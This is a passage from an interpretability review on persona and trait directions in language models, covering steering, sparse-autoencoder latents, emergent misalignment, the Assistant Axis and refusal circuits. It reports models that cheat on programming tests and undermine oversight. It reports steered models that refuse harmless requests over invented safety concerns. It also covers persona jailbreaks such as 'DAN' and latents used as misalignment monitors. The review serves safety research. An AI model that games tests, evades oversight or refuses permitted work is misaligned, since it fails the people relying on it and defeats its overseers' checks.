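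Galeone and colleagues tried to connect detection to refusal by rotating the detecting direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On a new set of questions, adding the rotated vector raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions. It caused one wrong answer or refusal among 55 questions about real things. However, they compared the rotated vector only with no steering on that set. In an earlier test on 20 fake names, the model declined 12 without steering, 17 with the unrotated vector and 18 with the rotated one, so the rotation may have contributed almost nothing to the increase in refusals.

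An experiment by Sadeghi and Becker comes closer to recording the model's own behaviour. They gave their three models 4,000 factual questions, allowed "I don't know" as an answer, and labelled each question by whether any of six attempts was correct. The models abstained on most questions, so the label mainly separated questions a model would say it couldn't answer from questions it would answer correctly.

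On questions the models had been getting wrong with inconsistent answers, adding the resulting mean difference raised the abstention rate by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. The best probe's direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, almost as much as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma. The direction that best reads a property may thus also steer it better when the labels describe what the model is about to do, although three properties are too few to establish this.

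Abstentions on confident errors rose by only 5, 4 and 2 points. Pushing harder along random directions also affected uncertain errors far more than confident ones. A direction's apparent power therefore depends partly on how confident the model already is in its answer.

The probe flagged uncertain errors more often than confident ones, but it did not separate them better in any model than a much simpler measurement, the spread of probability over the first word of the answer. If a model's visible output predicts a behaviour as well as an internal monitor does, the monitor's success adds little evidence about how the model represents that behaviour.

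### Recordings of personality

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for directions that predict the Big Five personality traits in Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model fill in a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, giving a rating and a short explanation in character for each item. They then put these explanations into a prompt, asked ten ordinary questions and recorded the model's internal activity. For every layer and trait, they used linear regression to find a direction that predicts the character's score.

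The fit of the regression is weak evidence by itself. Each trait has ten items on a five-point scale, which allows at most 41 different scores, and the researchers averaged the activity of all characters with the same score. The regression therefore had at most 41 data points, and with thousands of adjustable parameters it could fit almost anything. The better evidence is that the directions also separated adjectives associated with the high end of each trait from those associated with the low end, most clearly in the middle to late layers.

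Frising and Balcells tested steering by asking the model to choose the five statements that described it best from a list of ten. Half were extraverted, such as "I am the life of the party", and half were introverted. As they raised the steering strength, the model's choices shifted in steps from introverted to extraverted. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no effect at any strength they tried. Steering also seemed to have little effect on the model's answers to open questions, such as describing a difficult decision, but the researchers judged those answers only by reading them.

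Part of this failure may come from adding the vector only at the last token of the prompt, though at all layers. The description was in earlier tokens, which the vector did not change, and later attention heads could still bring its content forward. A vector added at one token may be too weak to override a whole paragraph about an extravert, in which case the result is little evidence about whether the direction is the model's extraversion variable.

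Reading and steering also succeeded with different vectors. The directions that separated the adjectives came from activity at the last token, but vectors from that position did not steer reliably. The vectors that steered best came from activity averaged over the whole prompt. Both kinds of vector predicted scores for characters described in the prompt. If Llama were asked to name the primary colours, its activity would presumably reflect the character description whether or not its answer sounded extraverted. These recordings therefore show that Llama represents the character it is told to play, but they are weaker evidence that the same directions produce extraverted behaviour.

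### Projections before and after training

Training offers a cleaner comparison because the researcher can give two versions of a model the same prompts. The change along a trait direction v is

shift = v·(average h after training) − v·(average h before training)

Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, proposed using shifts along these vectors to predict how fine-tuning changes a model's traits. A positive shift means the model's typical state has moved towards the trait, but how this affects behaviour depends on the network.

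In the four-number networks described earlier, v = (½, ½, ½, ½) and each behaviour follows either v·h (unified) or its own coordinate (scattered). The table shows three possible results of training them from a state of zero.

| State after training | Shift along v | Behaviours if unified | Behaviours if scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| (8, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8, 0, 0, 0 |
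| (4, −4, 0, 0) | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4, −4, 0, 0 |

In the unified network, the shift is enough to predict all four behaviours. In the scattered network, the same shift of 4 can accompany a rise in all four behaviours or in only one, and one behaviour can rise a lot while the projection stays the same. An experimenter could test for this difference by training copies of a model on different narrow tasks and checking whether every behaviour of the trait changes in step with the shift. A single trait score would hide most of the difference.

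Researchers make the same comparison with SAE latents. On the 44 prompts that Wang and colleagues used to test for misalignment, the rise in the toxic-persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned versions of GPT-4o from the aligned ones, and one prompt could be enough. They had first noticed the latent because it rose in nine of the misaligned models, so its success on those nine was partly a result of how they found it. They also restrict the claim to the models they analysed.

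Both networks could produce this separation. In the earlier tests of different misbehaviours, models trained on insecure code gave fewer wrong answers than models trained on bad advice, although both counted as misaligned. The latent was therefore a good indicator that something had gone wrong, but its rise alone was not enough to predict which misbehaviours would follow.

The written reasoning of some trained models is independent evidence for the view that bad training makes a model more likely to adopt a different character. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for certain answers, to make OpenAI's o3-mini give incorrect advice or insecure code. The original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT in its reasoning. Models rewarded for incorrect advice mentioned another persona on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice, and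 one example refers to a "bad boy" persona. But these models mentioned other personas only some of the time, and a model's written reasoning may not include everything that affects its answer.

### The latent as an early warning

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in training sets of 6,000, mixing insecure code with secure code, or subtly incorrect health advice with correct advice. Misalignment became visible when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The activation of the toxic-persona latent had already risen substantially at 5%, or 300 bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero.

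One possible explanation is that the models trained on 5% bad data were already misaligned but misbehaved too rarely for the test to catch. If a model gives one malicious answer in 1,000, a sample of 440 answers has about a 64% chance of containing no malicious ones. Sampling many more answers, or using prompts that make malice more likely, would test this.

The latent could also act as a gate, rising steadily with the share of bad data but producing the behaviour only after it crossed a threshold. One could test this by gradually adding the latent's direction to the 5% model and to the original. If the 5% model needed less of it to become misaligned, and the difference was about as large as the rise in its latent, then training would have moved it part of the way to the threshold.

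The GPT-4o model that learned to cheat on programming tests scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but its toxic-persona latent was more active than in a comparison model, though less active than in the broadly misaligned models. This suggests that the latent could serve as an early warning of problems the main test misses. In this case, tests for undermining oversight and inventing facts also revealed the problem.

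The third possibility is that the latent's activity can rise in models that never develop the trait. Vetter and colleagues found evidence of this in four open-weight models. For each of 23 latents that produced misalignment when added, they found the 1,000 web documents, out of a million, that activated it most. Many were about villains, domination or manipulation. Fine-tuning a model on a latent's documents raised that latent's activity in 21 of the 23 cases, and eight of the increases were among the model's 200 largest.

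Yet fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not produce coherent misalignment. Models trained on the raw documents often wrote text that resembled a web page instead of answering the question. For three of the latents, the researchers also turned documents into answers to suitable questions while preserving their content and tone. The highest misalignment rate after training on these answers was 4.6%, in a model whose answers were incoherent 32% of the time. Training on new questions and answers that a language model wrote based on the same documents produced misalignment in up to 10.8% of answers, with only 5% incoherent.

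A monitor that flagged every model in which one of these latents rose would therefore have flagged models whose main problem was garbled or off-topic text. Wang and colleagues tested a small set of mostly artificial fine-tuning tasks, so it is unknown how often this would happen in practice. They also note that they studied brief fine-tuning and already knew which misbehaviour to look for. Longer training may change a model's internal representations so much that a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model no longer describes them well.

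### Size of the shift and causal power

Finding the right latent without knowing the misbehaviour in advance is a separate problem. Wang and colleagues ranked latents only by how much they changed on the fine-tuning data, leaving out the misalignment prompts. The toxic-persona latent and three latents for sarcasm were still among the 100 that changed most. A researcher who read descriptions of all 100 might well have noticed these four, but would not have known which of the 100 caused anything.

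Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed between 7 and 27% of the latents in their autoencoders, and that a small fraction accounted for most of the total change. Among the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most, the majority had descriptions with no obvious connection to alignment. Many concerned the structure of a conversation or particular words. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in all four models, and latents for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell. But their steering experiments showed that the size of a latent's rise did not predict how much misalignment it could produce.

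One latent's rise can still separate aligned from misaligned models, because that result compares the same latent across many models, while the failed prediction compares many latents within one model. A latent's rise can indicate misalignment without causing it, just as a high thermometer reading can indicate illness without causing it. Latents also have different scales. Suppose latent A rises by 5 units and has no effect on behaviour, while latent B rises by 0.5 units and each unit adds 4 percentage points of misalignment. Latent B then accounts for 2 points and latent A for none, although A rose ten times as much.

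Steering results do not measure how much a latent contributes to the trained model's misbehaviour either, because the steering strength that works best may be far larger than the rise that training causes. A better test would add the latent to the aligned model by exactly the amount that training raised it, on the same kinds of prompt, and measure each misbehaviour separately. It would then return the latent to its original level in the misaligned model while leaving the other latents unchanged. If the first change reproduced much of the trained model's misbehaviour and the second removed it, the recordings and the interventions would both indicate that the model itself uses the direction to produce the trait.

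## Experiments that steer one direction under different personas

Most of the steering experiments so far were run on a model speaking as its default Assistant. With only one character to observe, an experimenter cannot easily tell whether a direction gives that character a trait or replaces it with a different character. A more direct test is to keep the direction and steering strength fixed, change the persona, and check whether the content of the effect changes too.

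Suppose an experimenter scores a model for cruelty and kindness under an evil persona and under the Assistant, then adds the same vector in both cases. Each pair in the table lists the cruelty score first and the kindness score second.

| What the vector does | Evil persona | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No vector added | 2, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Adds cruelty | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Selects a cruel character | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
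| Strengthens whatever the current character favours | 4, 0 | 0, 4 |

Testing only the evil persona would not show whether a vector adds cruelty or strengthens what the character already favours. Testing only the Assistant, and scoring only its cruelty, would not show whether the vector adds cruelty or selects a cruel character. The experiment therefore needs at least two personas and at least two behaviours.

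### The persona selection model

The idea that a direction might select a character fits a broader theory about how chat models work. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, when it learns to predict text. The training text contains real people, fictional villains and imaginary robots, and representing a character's beliefs and aims helps the model predict what that character will do next. Post-training, which turns the text predictor into a chat product, then elicits one character, the Assistant, and refines it. They credit the idea to earlier writers and describe their own contribution as naming it and collecting the evidence.

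Under this theory, we predict what a model will learn from an example by asking what sort of character would give this answer to this question. Training should make the Assistant more like that character. Someone who slips security holes into code without being asked is probably malicious or careless, so training on such code should make the Assistant worse in general, as it does in emergent misalignment. Someone who writes insecure code because the user asked for it is just being helpful, and models trained on the same code with such a request added do not become broadly misaligned.

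This is good evidence because the answers are the same and only the request differs. But there is a simpler explanation, which is that the second model may have learned a rule about what to do when someone asks for insecure code, and the test questions never ask for it.

Researchers trained a model on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German, without showing it any German replies. When they told the model that it was Pangolin, it replied in German. The model had learned a fact about a character and acted on it when playing that character.

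Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside models. Sparse autoencoders trained on a model before post-training usually still work afterwards. Some latents for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm are active on pre-training text in which people show those traits, and adding these latents gives the Assistant the same traits. This shows that the Assistant and other characters share representations. Those representations could be unified traits, such as a single sarcasm variable that every character uses, so the persona selection model can be true even if no steering direction is a gate.

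Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory is. Representations that a model reuses from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those it learns later, which would make the evidence look more favourable to the theory than it is. Some features appear only after post-training (fewer than 1% in one study), and these often relate to refusal or chat format. Marks and colleagues also expect that much heavier post-training could create goals that belong to no character, since networks trained from scratch learn chess without human examples.

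One of their experiments looked for preferences outside the Assistant's own words. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them, with heads for a dice problem and tails for planning to poison a city's water supply. The model then continued the user's message from the point where the coin lands. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the experiment, the model before post-training usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

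There are several possible explanations. On what Marks and colleagues call the shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster, the underlying model has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. On the operating system view, the model only simulates characters and has no goals, but some of the Assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate router view, in which post-training adds a simple mechanism that would act as a gate by choosing which character speaks.

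They illustrate the router with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Suppose developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case the denials would not be lies. A researcher who found a direction that produced the denials might call it a dishonesty direction in either case. Adding the direction while asking about other subjects would help distinguish the two cases, because a switch to Bob should make all of the model's knowledge appear to stop in 2020.

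A weakness of the theory is that it can fit a lot of behaviour that no human character would show. For example, models sometimes claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to a model that portrays the Assistant imperfectly. They may be right, but then an odd answer counts against the theory only if we can rule out poor portrayal. A stricter test would be to check predictions about what happens inside the model under different personas.

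### Why OpenAI's researchers describe a character

The best-known latent with a persona label is the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on pre-training text because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pre-training. They based the label on the texts that activated the latent most, mainly persona jailbreaks and quotations from villains. They also had OpenAI's o3 propose descriptions.

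This latent is most active when somebody disreputable is speaking, which is why they describe it as a simulated character. A latent for harmful subject matter would presumably also be active on a news report about fraud.

The steered answers fit this description fairly well, since the latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. A knowledgeable criminal would answer this way, whereas a general tendency to give bad answers should have increased the errors too. Misaligned o3-mini models also mentioned personas in their reasoning, including "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", from a well-known jailbreak. Wang and colleagues had not steered those models, so the mentions are evidence about the effects of bad training rather than about the direction.

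They add an argument from reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on bad advice shows the model thousands of complete answers, whose wording might carry a misaligned personality. In reinforcement learning, the model gets only a score for each answer it writes. It still became broadly misaligned, which suggests that it already had a representation of misaligned behaviour that the scores could strengthen.

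All of this would also be true if the latent represented malice in many characters rather than one particular character. In ordinary text, malice is most explicit in villains' quotations, and people who write jailbreaks usually ask for a persona without scruples. It would be more informative to record the latent's activation on prompts that assign a harmless persona, such as a pirate who gives accurate recipes, and on malicious text with no recognisable speaker, such as a list of instructions for sabotage. A latent for a character should be more active on a villain's small talk than on the sabotage instructions.

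### Mapping the space of personas

To study characters more generally, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, built vectors for 275 roles, ranging from professions such as accountant to ghosts and hive minds. They wrote the roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4. For each role, they gave Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B five system prompts and 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, and collected 1,200 answers from each model. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model fully played the role, played it while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it. The researchers then averaged the residual stream over the answers in each of the first two groups to get a separate vector for the role from each group.

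They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the role vectors. The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The Assistant, which was not one of the roles, was close to the consultants' end, 3% of the way from the most extreme role there to the one at the opposite end. It was somewhere in the middle on the next nine directions.

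This supports the idea that, for these models, the most important difference between characters is how much they resemble the Assistant. The method may exaggerate the importance of this difference, because the set of vectors covered both answers in which the model still identified itself as an AI and answers in which it did not. Some of the variation along the main direction therefore comes from how the researchers grouped the answers.

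For steering, Lu and colleagues used a simpler vector called the Assistant Axis, which is the Assistant's average state minus the average state of all the fully played roles. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models would normally adopt while still saying they were AI systems. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to drop that identity. Asked about its origins while playing an economist, Qwen normally named the company that developed it, but with some steering it said it was born in São Paulo. As a debugger, it took on the identity of Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

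Here the same direction produced different content in each role. It seems to act as a gate that makes the model commit to whichever character the prompt describes, so the content comes from the prompt and the model's knowledge of such people. With stronger steering, the content became less varied. Llama and Gemma moved towards a mystical, theatrical voice whatever the role, perhaps because the vector is an average over many roles and has some style of its own.

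Position on the axis is only indirectly related to harm. Lu and colleagues gave a model one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, recorded where its answer was on the axis, then asked one of 440 harmful questions. Models further from the Assistant gave more harmful answers, and harmful answers were very rare near the Assistant end. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52 in the three models, so position on the axis explains about 15 to 27% of the variation. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but demons gave harmful answers more often. Moving away from the Assistant therefore makes harmful characters possible, but something else determines which character the model becomes.

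Lu and colleagues also tested what happens when the model cannot move far from the Assistant. Their method, activation capping, changes the state only when its projection on the axis v falls below a limit τ:

h′ = h + (τ − v·h)v, if v·h < τ

The intervention sets the projection to τ and leaves all other states unchanged. The value of τ comes from the range of projections recorded in ordinary answers, so the intervention is less artificial than strong steering. Applying it at several layers cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

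In one conversation, a jailbreak told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading. With capping, Qwen still took the role, but it suggested legal alternatives or refused. If the axis selected complete characters, we would expect capping to remove the role as well as the harmful behavior. The role and the willingness to do harm evidently have partly separate causes.

Part of the axis seems to come from pre-training. When Lu and colleagues added it to models that had not gone through post-training and had them complete "My job is to", the answers mentioned therapists and consultants more often and religious purposes less often. The persona selection model would predict an Assistant that resembles helpful human professionals. But the researchers tested only three mid-sized open models, using role-play and conversations that other language models helped write. They also doubt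 that a linear direction captures everything about the Assistant.

### Latents that separate the Assistant from its roles

A single axis cannot show what the Assistant and a role have in common. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared them using sparse autoencoder latents at three depths of Gemma 3 4B. The model answered emotional messages as itself and as four personas: a janitor in a CD shop (Jamy), an English teacher (Jane), a factory robot, and a dog (Poppy). In a third setting, it wrote stories about characters who express emotions. The researchers kept latents that were active often enough and differed between the settings, steered with each one, and had a judge model describe the effect.

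Several of the latents produced typical Assistant habits, such as comforting the user or offering further help. When the team added one of these latents to a persona, the persona picked up the habit and kept its own identity, as in the opening table's row for a vector that adds a trait. Most of these latents had no effect on story characters. They were active in 82% of the Assistant's samples on average, 57% of the personas' samples, and at most about 2% of the stories. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a persona keeps a core of the Assistant and adds its own style, while a story character lacks that core.

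The comparison with stories is not entirely fair. In the other two settings, the user was expressing an emotion and expected a reply, but nobody in the story setting needed comfort. A latent for comforting users was therefore unlikely to be active there, whoever was narrating. A better comparison would include an upset user in every setting.

Danilov and colleagues also found latents that behave much like a switch between the detached Assistant and a fully played character. They call the corresponding state Immersive Simulation Mode. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each latent was active at least once. The Llama latent comes from a replication in Llama 3.1 8B.

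| Latent | Assistant | Jamy | Jane | Robot | Poppy | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no. 4360 | 7.7 | 100 | 98.3 | 90.8 | 96.7 | 100 |
| Gemma, no. 133 | 4.3 | 100 | 45.0 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama, no. 101460 | 0 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |

Adding the Gemma latents made the writing more literary and gave characters more depth and mannerisms. Subtracting them brought back the Assistant's manner, so the model seemed to be describing a character instead of speaking as one. The effect was similar for personas and stories, although the characters differed. These results are better evidence for a gate than the Assistant Axis alone, because the recordings and the steering agree.

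The latents were sometimes active without any role-play. Latent 133 was active in 23% of the Assistant's samples when the user expressed stress and in 16% when the user expressed anger. In some of these samples, the Assistant wrote theatrically or added stage directions. Subtracting the latent moved the answers back towards the Assistant's normal manner.

The switch may be less sharp than it looks in the table. This kind of autoencoder sets any activity below a learned threshold to zero, so a quantity that rises smoothly can appear to turn on all at once. Recording the raw projection on the latent's direction would show whether the change is gradual. The steering was also strong, at twice the highest activity the latent reached in the data. When the team removed a single latent, the associated behaviour rarely changed. They attribute this to other latents that carry the same information,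 and do not claim that the latents they found are necessary or sufficient for the mode.

Even random directions often have some effect at this strength. Of the 50 that the team tested as controls at each depth, between 40% and 72% had effects consistent enough to pass its test. None of them brought out the Assistant, however, so that effect depends on the particular latents.

### One preference direction under six personas

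Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) make the clearest use of the fixed-direction test in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They showed Gemma 3 27B pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a short story, and had it choose one to complete. From many choices they estimated a utility for each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model chooses more often. They then fitted a direction w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicted the utility from the activation h at the end of the user's message. The model had no persona instructions during this stage, so the preferences were the Assistant's. On new tasks, predicted and measured utilities correlated at about 0.87.

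The researchers added the direction to the words of one task and subtracted it from the words of the other. The vector they added or subtracted was at most 6% of the typical length of the model's state. Gemma chose a given task in about 1% of trials when they subtracted the direction from that task and in about 99% when they added it. Random directions had no effect.

They repeated this with six personas: an AI that believes it has an inner life, a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, and a sadist called Damien Kross. They picked these for their different tastes from a larger set of personas whose preferences they had measured. The share rose from about 5% to about 95% on average, and the smallest rise for any persona was 81 percentage points. A direction fitted only to the Assistant's choices therefore controls the choices of characters who like very different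 things.

Under every persona, the model picked the task to which the researchers had added the vector. We would expect this if the model used a single variable for how attractive a task is, in the same way under every persona. The result by itself therefore does not show that the direction's content changes with the persona. The evidence for that change comes from recordings.

Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject and wrote the start of a cooperative answer to each. The direction's score was 4.52 lower for the harmful answers when Gemma was the Assistant, but 1.15 higher when it was the evil persona. A similar predictor that used only a separate model's encoding of the text scored harmful answers lower in both cases, by 3.23 and 1.01. The reversal therefore seems to depend on how Gemma evaluates the text under the persona. The gap reversed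 cleanly only in Gemma, at the end of the answer. In Qwen 3.5 122B, and at the end of the user's message in both models, it shrank without reversing.

The direction also predicted each persona's preferences better than the Assistant's preferences did. The sadist's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's utilities and 0.24 with the direction's scores on the sadist's activity. The improvement is modest, since a correlation of 0.24 explains about 6% of the variation. Gilg and colleagues found that directions fitted to one persona remain biased towards that persona's preferences when applied to another. Personas share part of the representation, but each also has a part specific to it.

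On open questions, the researchers added the direction throughout the text. Under the evil persona, a judge's rating of how evil the answers were rose from 3.14 to 4.9. Under the Assistant, the rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale, at every dose. This resembles the vector in the opening table that strengthens whatever the current character favours. Such a direction would mean roughly "what this character favours", so whether it promoted cruelty or kindness would depend on the character.

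But the Assistant's behaviour does not fit that row completely. Harmful requests are among the Assistant's least preferred tasks, so strengthening its preferences should make it refuse them more firmly. Adding the direction instead raised its compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65%. The direction may instead make whatever it is added to seem favourable. When the researchers add it to every word, they also add it to the harmful request and, under the evil persona, to the description of the sadist.

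### Preference or obedience

Gilg and colleagues consider whether the direction makes the model comply with its persona prompt instead of representing what the character prefers. Greater compliance would also make Damien Kross, the evil persona, sound more evil. Their main argument against this is that the effect on choices depends on which task is steered. When they added the vector to a helpful task and subtracted it from a harmful one, the evil persona chose the helpful task, against its instructions. A vector for obedience should have pushed it towards the harmful task whichever task the vector was added to.

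They also moved the persona description to an earlier message to reduce its influence on the final choice. The steered task's share still ranged from 10 to 90%, compared with 6 to 94% when the description and the tasks were in the same message. The Assistant, which had no persona prompt, also responded strongly to the direction. With strong positive steering, it sometimes refused work it called beneath it, and with strong negative steering, it refused harmless requests because of invented safety concerns.

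These arguments are good for choices between tasks but weaker for the open-ended questions. In the example Gilg and colleagues print, the model was told to play Damien Kross, a sadist, and the user asked what makes a meaningful life. Without steering, Gemma refused the role and recommended empathy and growth. With steering, it played Kross and praised betrayal and suffering. The vector may have made the character more evil, or it may have stopped the model from refusing to play him. The average rating of 3.14 without steering could likewise come from a mixture of refusals and fully evil answers. Gilg and colleagues accept that the vector suppresses the refusal here.

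Scoring only the answers in which the unsteered model already plays the sadist would separate these explanations. Steering one part of the text at a time would also help. If adding the vector only to the persona description made the answers as evil as adding it everywhere, the direction would be acting on the model's attitude to the role. If adding it only to the user's question had that effect, the direction would be acting on the question through the character's tastes.

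Personas created by fine-tuning would be an even better test, because the model has no persona prompt to follow, but the evidence from them is mixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, a direction fitted to the ordinary model predicted the preferences of all eleven fine-tuned characters better than the ordinary model's preferences did. In Qwen 3.5 122B, a direction fitted to the ordinary model had a correlation of only −0.10 with the preferences of a version fine-tuned to be a sadist, and a direction fitted to the sadist had a correlation of only 0.05 with the ordinary model's preferences. These experiments recorded activations without steering them, and the steering result exists only for Gemma with personas set by a prompt. In a small test on Qwen, steering had almost no effect on choices, although the direction predicted them even better than in Gemma.

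Removing the direction from Gemma also left 98 to 99% of its choices unchanged, so the direction is sufficient but not necessary to control choices. Removing random directions changed more choices, 3 to 25%, which is surprising because a random direction usually makes up a tiny share of the model's internal state.

The same design could test the toxic-persona latent. A researcher could add the latent at one fixed strength while the model plays a nurse, a pirate, a con man and no role, then score each answer separately for malice, factual accuracy and how well the model stays in the role. If the nurse kept her medical knowledge and manner but gave patients dangerous advice, that would be evidence for a malice variable that can apply to any character. If all three characters spoke in the same voice and recommended the same crimes, the latent would more likely be selecting a particular character.

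## Tracing what a direction feeds into downstream

Researchers can also test a direction by finding which later attention heads and MLPs read it, meaning that their outputs change when the state's projection on the direction changes. The four interpretations of a successful steering result lead to different predictions about these components.

| Reading | What a trace should find |
|---|---|
| Unified trait | All the trait's behaviours depend on one later variable, and holding it fixed stops steering from changing any of them |
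| Scattered trait | Different behaviours depend on different components, which respond to different parts of the vector |
| Gate | A component strongly affects which stored content the model uses but supplies little of that content itself |
| Artificial push | The effect passes through components that stay inactive when the model shows the trait without steering |

Counting the components that read a direction isn't enough to tell a unified trait from a scattered one, because many components can read the same variable. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the model's activations at one written state, without changing the text. Under two sets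 of rules, the next state followed from the flipped bit 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% when they edited random directions. When they changed the next move, the model's next state changed to match, so later components were computing with the bit.

Under one set of rules, removing a single attention connection eliminated 94% of the effect. Under the other, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and four connections together accounted for about 69%. Yet the edit needed only one or two dimensions in both cases. Components throughout the model could likewise read from a malice direction even if it is a single variable.

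### Patching one component at a time

The basic method is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on the same text with and without steering and stores the output of every component after the steered layer. The researcher then repeats the unsteered run, but replaces one component's output with its steered version:

effect of c = score(unsteered run with c's steered output) − score(unsteered run)

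The score might be how much more likely the model is to refuse than to comply. A large effect means that c can carry the steering signal to the output.

Patching one component measures its own effect exactly but can mislead when components work together. Suppose the model refuses if either of two heads is active, and steering activates both. Copying one head's steered output into the unsteered run makes the model refuse, so that head appears to control refusal. Resetting the same head in the steered run changes nothing, because the other head is still active. If refusal required both heads, copying one would change nothing and resetting one would stop the refusal. Researchers therefore need to run both tests, on groups of components as well as single ones.

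Patching can also target the connections between components. Cheng and colleagues steered one layer of Llama 3.2 3B. The model has 124,441 connections from that layer onwards, too many to test one by one, so the researchers estimated each connection's effect by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the average rate at which the score changes with the receiver's input. They averaged this rate over several steering strengths between zero and full strength.

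Suppose a component outputs 0 until its input passes 1, after which its output rises by 1 for each further unit of input. If steering raises the input from 0 to 4, the output rises by 3. The rate of change at 0 is zero, so a single measurement there would predict no effect. Averaging the rates at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 gives 0.75, and 4 × 0.75 gives the correct rise of 3. In general, this method gives only an estimate, so researchers check the connections they select by letting steering act through those alone.

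Traits are also harder to trace because they appear over a whole answer. Cheng and colleagues generated a steered answer and fed it back into the model with and without steering. At each position where the two runs predicted different next tokens, they measured how far each connection moved the model towards the steered run's token. This procedure identified the tenth or so of connections that reproduced most of the refusal effect, while the rest reproduced almost none of it. But a tenth is still about 13,500 connections in Llama 3.2 3B, so the result narrows the search without explaining what the connections do.

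### How heads and MLPs respond to a refusal vector

An attention head weights each earlier token and copies a transformed version of the information there. Steering could change either step. Cheng and colleagues tested this by forcing the steered model to use the attention patterns, or the copied information, from an unsteered run. They also subtracted the steering vector from the input to the heads' copying step or to the MLPs, which blocks only its direct effect on them. They steered three models away from refusing harmful requests and towards refusing harmless ones. The table shows how much of the steering effect each block removed, in percentage points.

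| What they blocked | Average loss | Range across models and request types |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in where heads attend | 8.8 | 3 to 15 |
| Changes in what heads copy | 64.0 | 47 to 96 |
| The vector's direct effect on what heads copy | 47.0 | 17 to 86 |
| The vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.2 | 23 to 76 |

The refusal vector therefore acts mainly through what the heads copy and what the MLPs compute. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports a similar result for a reasoning vector added just before the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the attention pattern stayed the same. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of patching did not reveal where the vector's benefit came from. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that much of the extra effect of their trained directions came from changes in attention. A direction that makes a model commit to the role in its prompt might also act by changing attention, because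 later heads would have to read the role's description from earlier tokens. Freezing the attention patterns while steering along the Assistant Axis would test this.

An attention head's copying step is a fixed linear map, so the vector's direct contribution to the head's output points the same way whatever the text. Cheng and colleagues calculated this contribution for the most important heads and checked which words it made more likely. One head in Gemma 2 2B mapped all three of their refusal vectors to words meaning "forbidden", even though one of the vectors did not make any recognisable words more likely by itself. Another head counteracted the others, and its contribution yielded harm-related words only when the researchers reversed its sign.

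Different heads thus turn one direction into different signals, some of which oppose each other. The heads could belong to several mechanisms or carry out different steps of one. The words show what each head adds, but not whether separate behaviours depend on separate heads.

Looking only at what each component adds to the output could easily miss a gate. *How Alignment Routes* (2026), a study of how alignment training controls a model's answers, found a head in layer 17 that directly contributes less than 1% of the output signal. But swapping the head's output between runs had a clear effect, and disabling it reduced the contributions of later heads. The paper calls it "a trigger, not a carrier". About 23% of the direct contribution came from MLPs, which the study did not break down into features, so part of what the head triggers is still unexplained.

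### Attribution graphs

Heads and MLPs are coarse units, because one MLP can do many unrelated things. Attribution graphs divide the computation more finely. They use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what an MLP does to its input. Replacing each MLP with a transcoder turns its work into a short list of active features. The graph then links features across layers:

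contribution of feature s to feature t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

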